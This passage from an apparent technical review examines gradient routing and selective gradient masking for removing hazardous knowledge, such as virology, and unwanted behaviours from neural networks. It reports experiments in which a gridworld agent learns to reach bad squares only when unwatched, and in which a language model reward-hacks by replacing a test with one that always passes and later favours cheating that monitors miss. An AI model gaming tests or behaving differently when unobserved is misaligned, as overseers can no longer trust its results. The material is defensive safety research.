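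Weight decay can change a parameter even when its gradient is zero. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, ran into this problem when they added 32,000 tokens, mostly for Indian languages, to a model's vocabulary. They meant to train only the new tokens' rows in the vocabulary matrices, so they set the gradient of all the old rows to zero. Over 8,000 steps, weight decay still moved the old rows by about 4%. The score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage where guessing would give 25%, was 79.0% in the original model, 71.5% after they added the tokens, and 34.0% after the training.

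Saving the old rows before every step and restoring them afterwards fixed the drift, but training on Indian-language text alone brought the score back to only 50.0%, because the new tokens competed with the old ones for probability in every prediction. Drift may therefore not explain all of the earlier drop. Mixing in 10% English text brought the score back to 79.0%.

This mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, because its optimizers skip a parameter whose gradient is missing but take a normal step if the gradient is zero. PyTorch stores one gradient for a whole matrix, so when a program freezes only some of the rows, those rows get zero gradients and the optimizer still updates them.

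This drift is less serious when the goal is to confine dangerous knowledge, because leftover momentum carries nothing from the current example. If the program zeroes a virology text's gradient before it reaches the optimizer, the protected weights learn nothing from that text, even if they move. But the drift can damage parts that should stay fixed, and weight decay can gradually shrink the weights of a removable module that trains only on rare texts.

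Knowledge can leak if the program applies the mask after Adam has processed the gradient. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a method for reducing forgetting, computes Adam's update from the full gradient and then cancels it for selected weights. If a developer used that order to keep virology out of the main model, the virology gradient would already be in Adam's running average m, and it would move the weights when the mask next allowed an update, on the next harmless text. Strict isolation requires keeping the excluded gradient out of both running averages, m and v, and also blocking the update. The separate optimizers that Roland and colleagues use do both for a whole module, because skipping an optimizer's step also leaves its running averages unchanged.

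## Gradient routing: choosing which parameters learn from which data

Most of the stop-gradients and frozen weights described so far apply to every training example alike. In gradient routing, which gradients are blocked depends on the example, so one text can update one part of a network while the next text updates another. Cloud and colleagues proposed the method in 2024, and their experiments test whether knowledge of a subject ends up in the region that its examples update, which the masks alone don't guarantee.

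### Weights on the edges of the backward pass

A network and its loss form a computation graph. Each node is a value that the program computes, and an edge leads from each value to every value that depends on it directly. Backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss at a node v by summing over the nodes u that v feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each term of that sum by a number α:

routed derivative at v = Σ over u of α(v,u) · (routed derivative at u) · (change in u per unit change in v)

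The sum starts from a derivative of 1 at the loss. Each example can have its own α for each edge, and setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. The forward pass doesn't use α, so α doesn't change the prediction or the loss.

In the two-unit network from the beginning, w2 had a gradient of −1. An α on the edge from h2 to the output multiplies that gradient. With α = 0 it becomes 0, as with a stop-gradient, and with α = 0.5 it becomes −0.5. α can also be negative. With α = −0.75 the gradient becomes +0.75, so the step lowers w2 on an example that would normally raise it.

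As with the stop-gradient, v2 keeps its full gradient unless α is also zero on v2's own edge. Setting α to zero there masks the gradient on parameters, so the definition covers both activation masks and parameter masks. Cloud and colleagues masked only activations, and only in a few layers, so some weights above the masks could still learn from the routed examples.

The implementation takes one line per layer:

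output = mask · act + (1 − mask) · stop-gradient(act)

In the forward pass, the two terms add up to the activation. If act is 2 and the mask is −0.75, they are −1.5 and 3.5. In the backward pass, only the first term passes error back, so the error is multiplied by the mask. A developer usually needs just one mask for the forget set and one for the retain set, and the extra multiplications add almost nothing to the total computation.

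### Splitting an encoding of handwritten digits

The first experiment trained an autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. An encoder compressed each image into 32 numbers, called the encoding, and a decoder reconstructed the image from them. Masks let the digits 0–4 train the encoder only through one half of the encoding and the digits 5–9 only through the other half. One penalty discouraged large values in the encoding, and another discouraged correlations between its halves.

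To see what each half contained, Cloud and colleagues trained extra decoders that each received only one half and could not change the encoder. If such a decoder can't learn to draw a 3, its half holds little usable information about 3s. The table gives the average error per pixel for a decoder that received the half meant for 5–9.

| How the encoder trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
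| Routing, with penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties, separate main decoders for the two groups | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, with penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties, only the digits 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, penalty on large values, only the digits 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With both routing and penalties, the split was clear, since the decoder drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The encoder in the fourth row was never trained on digits below 5, yet it encoded them just as well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. This may be why routing alone did not produce the split. Controlling which examples update a region doesn't control what else the region is useful for, so a region trained only on harmless biology could still represent a good deal of dangerous biology.

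The masks also did not stop the encoder's lower layers from learning from all ten digits, because every digit's error still reached those layers through one half of the encoding or the other.

The penalties caused much of the split, since the last row shows a fairly good one without any routing. Routing still helped in a harder version where only the digits 5–9 had a mask and the other digits trained both halves. With a stronger penalty on the half being tested, the errors were 0.23 and 0.13.

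Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment on an image classifier with 100 classes, sending 50 classes to each half of its internal channels. The halves again specialised, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly. Quick checks suggested that the routing caused the drop, rather than the penalty.

### Routing a single word

Cloud and colleagues tried to make a language model represent one concept in a chosen dimension of its residual stream. They trained a transformer with 303 million parameters on educational web text. When the next token was " California", masks in layers 6 to 18 zeroed the gradient on every dimension of the residual stream except the first. All other tokens trained the model normally.

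A language model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's output vector with the residual stream. After training, the output vector for " California" lined up best with the first dimension. A few variants of the word came close behind, along with Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, although none of these had a mask. Further down, the list includes less clearly related tokens, such as "timeout" and "villain".

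Subtracting 30 from that dimension midway through the network made the model write about California and other states. The text was not always sensible, and one sample describes Californian wine as the third largest industry in Florida. Another of the five published samples is about the nervous system and doesn't mention a state.

So the masks put the concept where Cloud and colleagues wanted it. The spread to other states is weaker evidence than it looks. Words with related meanings tend to have similar output vectors in any language model, so once California's vector pointed along the first dimension, Oregon's would probably have pointed partly the same way. Cloud and colleagues also didn't delete the dimension in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model could have worked without it.

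### Expand, Route, Ablate

The procedure for removing knowledge is named Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) after its three steps. Cloud and colleagues tested it on an eight-layer, 28-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on 400,000 children's stories. The forget set was the forest and tree stories described earlier.

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
2. Route: on forest stories, let the new neurons learn as usual but reduce or reverse the gradient at the original ones.
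3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then repair the model by fine-tuning it on 64 other stories, usually for no more than two steps.

The strength of the routing depends on the token. " tree" makes up about 1% of the tokens in forest stories and never occurs in other stories, so its mask on the original neurons is −0.75. These neurons receive a signal that makes them worse at predicting " tree". " bird" is about four times as common in forest stories as elsewhere, and its mask is 0.27. For " mom" the mask is almost 1, which leaves the gradient nearly unchanged.

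A control model went through the same expansion, deletion and repair without routing, and deleting its extra neurons made almost no difference. The loss that ERA's deletion caused therefore came from the routing. This is good evidence that masks can make a chosen region responsible for labelled material.

To imitate imperfect labelling, Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as retain data. Whenever some labels were missing, ERA raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives approximate readings from their chart. With half of the forest stories labelled, ERA raised the loss by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. ERA's increase was still larger after a relearning test on 64 forest stories.

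When every forest story was labelled, the methods ranked differently. RMU, which corrupts a trained model's activations, reached the highest loss on forest stories, but it lost most of its effect in the relearning test. Filtering was the most robust in that test. ERA did about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for its general damage to the model, and applying RMU on top of ERA was more robust than using either method alone. A developer with perfect labels would therefore have reason to prefer ERA to filtering only to avoid training a second model from scratch.

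Labelled experts did much worse than gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues built a version of DEMix with two experts per layer, one for labelled forest stories and one for everything else, and then deleted the forest expert. Unless every forest story was labelled, the model predicted forest stories better after the deletion than before. The remaining expert had trained on far more text, including all the unlabelled forest stories, and had to predict those stories without the forest expert during training. Under gradient routing, both regions take part in every prediction, which is also the proposed reason why learning from unlabelled examples might occur in the same region as learning from labelled ones.

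### Ignorance or damage

A higher loss on forest stories could mean that the model has lost its knowledge of forests, or that it writes worse in general. ERA's loss on the retain set also rose, roughly in proportion to how much data the masks covered. The worse writing is visible in a sample that Cloud and colleagues published from an ERA model trained on 1.6 million stories. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, the model produced "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty" before it recovered.

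The samples about an oak tree are more revealing. The model trained on filtered data stayed fairly fluent but didn't know what an oak tree was. In one of its stories, the tree is shiny, is named Bob, and goes to the shop for thread. The ERA model's sentences were incoherent, but one of them put squirrels on a branch. Two samples per model are weak evidence, but the ERA model's read more like the output of a model that has lost the ability to write about trees than one that never learned about them.

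The negative masks raise a related doubt. They train the original neurons to make words like "tree" less likely while the new neurons train to make them more likely, so deleting the new neurons might just leave the suppression behind. Cloud and colleagues shared this worry and ran a preliminary check. Compared with a model trained on filtered data, the ERA models had a higher loss on the unrouted tokens in forest stories and a lower loss on the routed ones. If suppression were the main cause, the routed tokens should have had the highest loss. But their lower loss also means that some ability to predict those words survived outside the deleted neurons.

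### Twenty words from virology

The experiment closest to the safety proposal used a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and added roughly half of the forget set from WMDP-bio, a benchmark for hazardous biology knowledge, so that the model saw some virology. They chose 20 tokens, such as "COVID", "RNA", " virus", " cell" and " vaccine". On these tokens, the masks cut the gradient at all but 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

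After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text. To test relearning, they then trained it for 20 steps on two texts from the forget set and recorded the lowest loss. The table shows the loss at each stage, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Text | Original model | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
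| Virology (WMDP-bio) | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

The deletion by itself raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.939, even more than on virology. Because the loss is a logarithm, this means that the model's probability for the correct next token fell, on a geometric average, to about a seventh of its former value. On virology it fell to a little under a fifth. A model in this state would be useless, so the 80 neurons per layer had clearly become important to far more than virology.

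The difference appeared only after the repair. Loss was then 0.032 above its original value on ordinary text and 0.182 above on virology text, which are perplexity increases of about 3% and 20%. The gap hardly shrank when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation. This is the strongest part of the result, since it means that masks on a short list of words also affected how well the model could predict the text around them.

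But the comparison was uneven, because the repair used about 4.2 million tokens of varied web text, whereas the relearning test repeated two virology texts. Any badly damaged model might recover more slowly on technical papers than on the kind of text used to repair it, even without routing. Unlike the story experiment, the virology experiment had no control without routing that could rule this out. Some of the gap may therefore come from the repair rather than from where the model had stored virology.

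The table also has no row for harmless biology. Words like "cell", "gene" and "DNA" are used throughout biology, so the model may have become equally bad at explaining photosynthesis. We also can't tell from a 0.182 increase in loss whether the model could still answer a question about viruses. The experiment supports the modest claim that routing a few words can make a broader subject somewhat harder to recover than ordinary text, but it doesn't show that virology can be removed cleanly.

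### An agent that knows when it is watched

The last experiment concerned behaviour instead of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to move around a five-by-five grid. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* gives the agent's size as 273,000 parameters. One square holds a diamond and another a ghost, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either. The agent should go to the diamond, but the training program can tell the two apart only when the square the agent reaches is under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when watched.

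The agent has two experts and a gate g between 0 and 1:

output = g · diamond expert + (1 − g) · ghost expert

The agent gets the same reward for reaching either square. When the training program has data on which one the agent reached, masks let only the matching expert learn, and a separate loss trains the gate to favour that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network learns as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues fixed g at 1, which removed the ghost expert.

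With oversight on 1% of squares, the remaining agent did better than the alternatives. At 5%, it did as well as the other methods did at about 30%. One alternative punished the agent for each ghost it was seen to reach and rewarded it otherwise. That agent learned to avoid watched ghosts and to visit unwatched ones whenever they were closer. Another alternative trained only on episodes with a known outcome, and it never led to the best behaviour when oversight was below 40%, however long training lasted.

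Both the gate and the masks were necessary for specialisation. With the gate fixed at one half, the experts specialised early in training, but on average this specialisation faded. With a trained gate and no masks, they didn't specialise reliably.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient routing. The scores come from the end of training, and the punished agent got worse late in training as it learned to exploit the missing labels. A developer who set aside a few labelled episodes for testing could have stopped it earlier, which would probably have narrowed the gap. Training also involved about 10 million runs of 32 moves, so even at 1% there could be around 100,000 labelled outcomes, which is a lot for a world with 25 squares.

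The remaining agent also almost never headed for the ghost, but it walked into the ghost when it lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Cloud and colleagues attribute such problems to localising a disposition rather than an ability. Both experts need to be able to find their way to a square, but they differ in which square they head for. When a developer deletes a disposition, the rest of the model has to take over situations it never handled alone, and it may handle them badly. Further training could fix that, but could also bring the unwanted disposition back.

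### Steering in larger models

Two years later, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested the same idea on much larger language models. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, or collecting a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved number puzzles in code, and could get full marks by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes. A monitor flagged every use of this trick. Flagged attempts updated only a removable adapter, a set of extra neurons beside each MLP, while all other attempts updated both this adapter and a second one.

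With both adapters in place, the model used the trick in up to 38% of its attempts. Deleting the removable adapter reduced cheating of any kind to nearly zero. In a control run where every attempt updated both adapters, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one was deleted. Most of the improvement therefore came from the masks, not just the deletion. This experiment demonstrates steering more cleanly than the virology one, though it started from a finished model and removed a habit instead of a body of knowledge.

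The method needed a change to the optimizer, Adam, which divides each update by the typical gradient size. If masks zero many of an adapter's gradients, this divisor shrinks, so the remaining updates grow and partly cancel the routing. The program therefore computed the divisor from what the gradients would have been without masks.

### The cost of choosing

A developer who uses gradient routing must choose which data to route, which region to route it to, and how strong the masks should be. Cloud and colleagues found the results sensitive to all three, and warn that so much tuning might be impractical in larger models. Some of the effects were hard to predict. For example, deleting the region harmed performance on the retain set much more when they routed to attention heads instead of MLP neurons.

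The language experiments with gradient routing also selected data one token at a time, ignoring the surrounding text. This worked better than one might expect, but " cell" gets the same mask in a text about viruses as in one about prisons. A whole document would often be a better unit. *Learn to be Unlearned* groups the training texts by meaning and splits the parameters into separate blocks. This requires no labels, but a developer would still have to hope that one of the groups matches the dangerous topic.

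Even after tuning, ERA made the story model noticeably worse at ordinary stories, and Cloud and colleagues suspected a flaw in how they had applied the method. Later work by Shilov and colleagues, a group that includes Cloud, supports this. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. Their version of the method, which masks parameters in every layer, had a lower loss on English and a higher loss on Spanish than the 2024 version at every labelling rate they tested, so at least some of the damage came from the choice of masks. Filtering still gave a lower loss on English than their version did.

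## Absorption: whether unlabelled examples follow the labelled ones

The second premise depends on absorption, the tendency of unlabelled examples to update mostly the same region as the labelled ones. Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing outperformed filtering on the forest stories when some labels were missing.

### Why the region might take over

The argument is that routed examples build features in the chosen region, such as a unit that responds to text about forests. These features also help the network predict similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them. Because every gradient depends on the error, the rest of the network then receives a weaker signal to learn the same features.

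As a numerical example, suppose the two-unit network from the beginning, whose target was 3, first receives an example with a label that routes it to unit 2. The mask keeps w1 and v1 fixed, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises v2 to 0.7 and w2 to 1.1. The same example then arrives again without a label, so no mask applies. The middle column below gives the gradients for this unlabelled pass.

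| Unlabelled example | No routed step before it | After one routed step | After one routed step, unit 2 left out of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2 | 2.54 | 1 |
| Error | −1 | −0.46 | −2 |
| Gradient of v1 | −1 | −0.46 | −2 |
| Gradient of w1 | −2 | −0.92 | −4 |
| Gradient of v2 | −2 | −1.01 | 0 |
| Gradient of w2 | −1 | −0.64 | 0 |

Unit 1 gets less than half the signal it would have had without the routed step. The two units' gradients started out equal in overall size, but unit 2's are now about 17% larger because its weights have grown. A few more routed steps would bring the error close to zero, and unit 1 would then get almost no signal from the unlabelled example.

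The last column shows why the region has to take part in the prediction. If the program leaves unit 2 out on unlabelled examples, what unit 2 has learned can't reduce the error, so unit 1 has to learn all of it again. Cloud and colleagues say this is why DEMix did so badly in their comparison.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* treats the two effects in the middle column as separate mechanisms. It calls the smaller error inoculation and uses absorption only for the larger share of each update that goes to the region. The distinction matters for new facts, such as a mutation that an unlabelled paper describes but no labelled text mentions. The region's virology features may help predict the rest of the sentence, but the model will still give the mutation a low probability, so the error there is large. Whether the fact ends up in the region then depends on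 absorption, which requires the region's units to be active on that sentence and to have outgoing weights strong enough to draw most of the update.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Absorption requires the region to be active on unlabelled data, but this activity also leads the rest of the network to depend on the region. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, addresses this by sorting the training data into three classes.

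| Class of data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | Normal | Gradients of all retained parameters set to zero | Removable region only |
| Confidently harmless | Removable region set to zero | Normal | Retained parameters only |
| Everything else, called unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |

The second class, which trains the model to work without the region, can be a fairly small sample, leaving most of the data in the third class, where absorption can happen. After training, the developer sets the region's weights to zero. In the main experiments, the region consisted of 64 MLP hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads in every block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.

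SGTM masks parameters because masking activations lets the outgoing weights learn from the unwanted text and distorts the gradients below the mask. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by training several variants on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. The variant with activation masks like those used in 2024 finished with roughly the same losses as a model trained without the biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its training. Two other variants masked parameters but let all data update some of them, either the output projections alone or both the output projections and the attention heads. Both kept more general knowledge than full SGTM, but they forgot so much less biology that even simple filtering offered a better trade-off.

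### Removing Spanish with some of the labels missing

The cleanest test of absorption used children's stories in two languages. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate an English collection into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both languages, a total of 1.2 billion tokens. They made the Spanish stories the forget set, classed a quarter of the English stories as confidently harmless, and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled class, as if a classifier had missed them.

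Deleting the region can make the probabilities of Spanish words far too low, which raises the loss even if no knowledge has been removed. To correct for this, they trained one extra number per vocabulary token after the deletion, using text in both languages, and reported the corrected losses.

With filtering, the Spanish loss dropped quickly as soon as the filter missed even a few stories, while with SGTM it dropped much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, the SGTM model's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a model that had never seen any Spanish. Its English was somewhat worse, with a loss about equal to what the model with 99% of the Spanish filtered out had reached four-fifths of the way through training. At that point, the filtered model had a lower Spanish loss than the SGTM model, so SGTM's high Spanish loss isn't just the result of a weaker model overall.

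Further runs varied how many Spanish stories the classifier missed and how many English stories it flagged by mistake. Filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. The SGTM model's English was worse than the filtered model's across most of the range, though the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

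### How much leaks into the rest of the model

Losses don't say how much a model has learned from the stories without labels, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into amounts of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss:

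leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

When a fifth of the Spanish stories had no label, the SGTM run included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

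In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and leakage was lower in the larger models at every labelling rate. They find this encouraging for much larger models.

The trend in these figures may owe as much to training data as to model size. The larger models trained on more data, with more than eight times as many steps for the largest as for the smallest, so their regions saw far more labelled Spanish. The leakage figures may also be too low, because they use losses without the correction for absurdly low probabilities. If deleting the region suppressed Spanish words as well as removing knowledge of them, the raw loss would be too high and the leakage would look smaller than it was. An ordinary model that has seen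 little Spanish has had no region deleted, so the comparison may make SGTM look better than it is. Even so, the error would have to be enormous for the true leakage to be near 1 when the measured value is 0.007.

### Where unlabelled text sends its updates

The leakage results show that little Spanish survived the deletion, but absorption may not be the reason. To check more directly, Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish and English test stories through an SGTM model without masks and measured the size of the gradient in each part of the network relative to the size of that part's weights.

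Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable region than in the retained parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The region also got a much stronger signal from Spanish than from English. Absorption predicts both results. But the retained parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. On this evidence, unlabelled Spanish text also affects the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues suggest that size is the wrong measure and that the direction of the gradients matters too, but they leave the question to future work. They could be right, since a gradient that improves the model's general storytelling may be as large as one that improves its Spanish verbs.

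Comparing relative gradients also favours the region, which holds about one thirty-second of the weights in each block. If its weights are of typical size, equal relative gradients would mean that the retained weights in the blocks move more than five times as far overall. The model in this test had also trained with a label on every Spanish story, so its region was as specialised as it could be. The test therefore shows where updates from unlabelled text would go in a well-sorted model, but not what happened during the runs with missing labels, especially near the start, when the region had no features yet that could absorb anything.

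*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, from a second group, mentions exploratory experiments with the same measurement, in which gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters. The paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak. These experiments used small reinforcement learning tasks and added adapters to an already trained model, so they don't contradict the earlier finding. But the direct evidence for the mechanism still comes mainly from one model trained on children's stories.

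### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the largest SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A topic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers treated a tenth of all other articles as confidently harmless and the rest as unlabelled. They withheld no labels this time, because ordinary labelling already misses a lot of biology. For example, an article on a disease is labelled as medicine, but much of it may be biology.

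They compared SGTM with two filters, a weak one that dropped only the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to compare, they calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well. A figure of 90% means the model is only as good as an ordinary one trained with a tenth of the computation.

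| Computation shortfall after removal | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (should be high) | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

Both filters improved general knowledge, because the whole training budget went to the remaining articles, while SGTM incurred a 5–6% penalty. But at any given level of general knowledge during training, or of knowledge in neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Its higher biology loss was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones. The pattern was much the same when Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the forget set.

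These figures fit the absorption argument. The SGTM model was trained on the same medical articles as the weakly filtered one but ended up with less biology knowledge, as expected if the biology in those articles mostly updated the removable region. But it also lost a good deal of medicine, chemistry and earth science, 38% against 7%. Deleting the region may have removed only the biology in those articles, or some of the medicine too. A developer who wants a model useful to doctors would need to know which.

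Part of the result has another explanation, because the complete SGTM model already had a shortfall of 85% on biology before the deletion. It had trained on every biology article, but only one head and 64 hidden units per layer could learn from the labelled ones, and that was evidently not enough. So the masks had kept most of the biology from forming anywhere, and the deletion removed only the remainder. This is also a problem for the absorption argument, since a region that predicts biology badly can't reduce the error on unlabelled biology by much. When the region was four times as wide and all data could update the down-projections and embeddings, the shortfall on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. This setup is a better basis for absorption and gives a more useful complete model, but it removed less biology than filtering did.

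### How quickly the biology comes back

In the relearning test on these models, the fine-tuning text was half biology and half other articles. The RMU model took 50 steps (13 million biology tokens) to relearn biology, and the weakly filtered model took 325 (85 million). SGTM and the strictly filtered model each took 350 (92 million).

The sevenfold lead over RMU is large enough to show that SGTM does more than hide knowledge. The lead over the weak filter is only 8%, and SGTM's weaker general knowledge could explain it, since a weaker model would be slower to relearn anything. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from when their general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. The weakly filtered checkpoint took about as long to relearn biology as SGTM did. SGTM recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of its biology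 knowledge was only hidden. It relearned faster than the strict filter's checkpoint for about 100 steps.

Both SGTM and the weak filter exposed the model to all the unlabelled biology in medical and chemical articles. If SGTM had moved most of that biology into the region and then deleted it, the SGTM model should have relearned clearly more slowly than the weakly filtered one, but it did not once the comparison accounted for general ability. The relearning test is therefore good evidence that SGTM removes knowledge about as deeply as an ordinary filter, but it gives little evidence that SGTM removes the biology the filter missed.

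### Labels that are missing for a reason

The Spanish experiment removed labels from randomly chosen stories. The unlabelled Spanish stories were therefore similar to the labelled ones, and a region that had learned from the labelled ones was as well prepared for the rest as it could be. Real classifiers tend to miss the documents that least resemble typical examples of the topic, such as a protocol in laboratory shorthand or a forum thread that never names the virus. The region's features are also least likely to be active on those documents, so absorption could be weakest on the texts where a developer most needs it.

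Roland and colleagues also removed labels without regard to content. Their switchable modules beat filtering with half of the labels missing, but they say this advantage under partial labelling needs further study, and they list errors that depend on the data as an open question.

The Wikipedia data comes closer to a realistic labelling error, because the biology in medical articles is unlabelled for a systematic reason. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with the same design, applying SGTM for a different fraction of the training in each. They then compared the models' internal representations of different subjects, without deleting the region. As expected, the more SGTM a model had, the further its representation of biology moved from those of the other subjects. Medicine, chemistry and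 earth science also moved away from subjects like history, though only a quarter to a third as far, even though SGTM had treated them as the same kind of data as history. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, with the unlabelled biology in medical articles drawing on the biology region. That is a reasonable guess, but medical and biological articles also share a lot of vocabulary, so a change in how the model represents biology might shift its representation of medicine even if the medical articles had updated nothing in the region.

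The reward hacking experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested systematic errors by using monitors that could never detect certain forms of cheating. Deleting the removable adapter removed the undetected forms as well. In the main experiment, this can be explained without absorption. The complete model already earned its reward with the trick the monitor could detect, so it had little to gain from trying others, and there was hardly any undetected cheating to learn from. Some of the smaller environments are more informative, because the model kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training and the deletion still suppressed it. Inoculation or absorption could explain that result. By contrast, penalizing detected cheating taught the models to prefer the forms the monitor missed.

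Absorption may be harder for knowledge than for habits. Two ways of cheating can share a general tendency to cheat, so a region that has learned the tendency covers both. Two facts about different viruses share much less, so learning one doesn't give the region the other.

### The case for filtering

In September 2025, before SGTM appeared, Cleo Nardo's forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* used absorption as its first argument. If a filter misses some dangerous text, the model must store what it learns from that text in its general parameters. With routing, the model can use the region that already stores the labelled material, and it gains nothing by storing the same thing again elsewhere. Nardo added that the region must be large enough, and results from the Wikipedia model later showed that this is a constraint in practice.

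A commenter writing as "the gears to ascension" called this the main crux and doubted it. Error also flows backwards through the region's weights, and the commenter expected it to teach the region's knowledge to the layers below. The commenter put the probability at 63% that the network would still learn the bad behaviour noticeably better than under filtering, and suggested a stop-gradient behind the region. (A later edit conceded that the post described experiments that already existed.)

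The worry is correct about how backpropagation works. SGTM blocks this route for labelled text but not for unlabelled text. Leakage includes whatever reaches the lower layers by this route, and it was small in the Spanish test, which is evidence against the commenter's estimate for small models and random errors. The suggested stop-gradient would close only one path, because the residual stream would still carry error past the region.

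Jack Sanderson objected on practical grounds that companies training leading models care a great deal about performance. In the 2024 experiments, better forgetting came with worse results on everything else, which doesn't happen with filtering. Sanderson added that filtering had been shown to resist relearning in models with downloadable weights, while routing had not. Sanderson thought the main benefit of routing was that it is feasible more often, since partial labels are much easier to get than complete ones. A reader of the forum announcement by Cloud and colleagues thought absorption was probably crucial in large training runs, but was unsure whether the penalty for using such methods could ever be less than a factor of ten.

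SGTM addresses some of this. Its compute penalty on general knowledge was 5–6%, far below a factor of ten, and it resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Both results come from a model with 254 million parameters, and the filters still did better on general knowledge.

Filtering has improved too. The filters in the Wikipedia experiment dropped whole articles, so any biology in a medical article was kept or lost along with the medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. For the same loss on medical text, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. Token filtering left the largest model about as capable in medicine as a model trained on unfiltered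 data with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

Rathi and Radford also disagree with Shilov and colleagues about scale. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to get harder as models grow, because research on data poisoning has found that a roughly constant number of bad documents is enough to influence a model of any size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size. Poor labels made it less effective, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text, including some harmless material, provided that the training run was large enough. This is another way to address the problem that absorption is supposed to solve, but a more cautious threshold helps only with documents that the classifier scores as at least slightly suspicious. For documents it scores as entirely harmless, the developer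 can rely only on absorption, and the Spanish experiment can't show how well absorption would work there because its labels were missing at random.

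## Dropout, and why a removable part must not become indispensable

A region can absorb unlabelled text only if it contributes to the predictions on that text, but every other unit then learns with the region's output present and may come to depend on it. The third premise is that a developer can still delete the region without breaking the rest of the model. Dropout, which applies a random mask in the forward pass during training, is the standard way to make units less dependent on each other.

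### Random masks

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) keeps each hidden unit with probability p, usually about a half, and sets the others to zero. It makes a new random choice of units for every training example and runs the forward and backward passes on only those units. After training, it keeps all units on and multiplies their outgoing weights by p. If p is a half, a unit that contributed 1 to the next layer half of the time now contributes 0.5 every time, so its average contribution stays the same.

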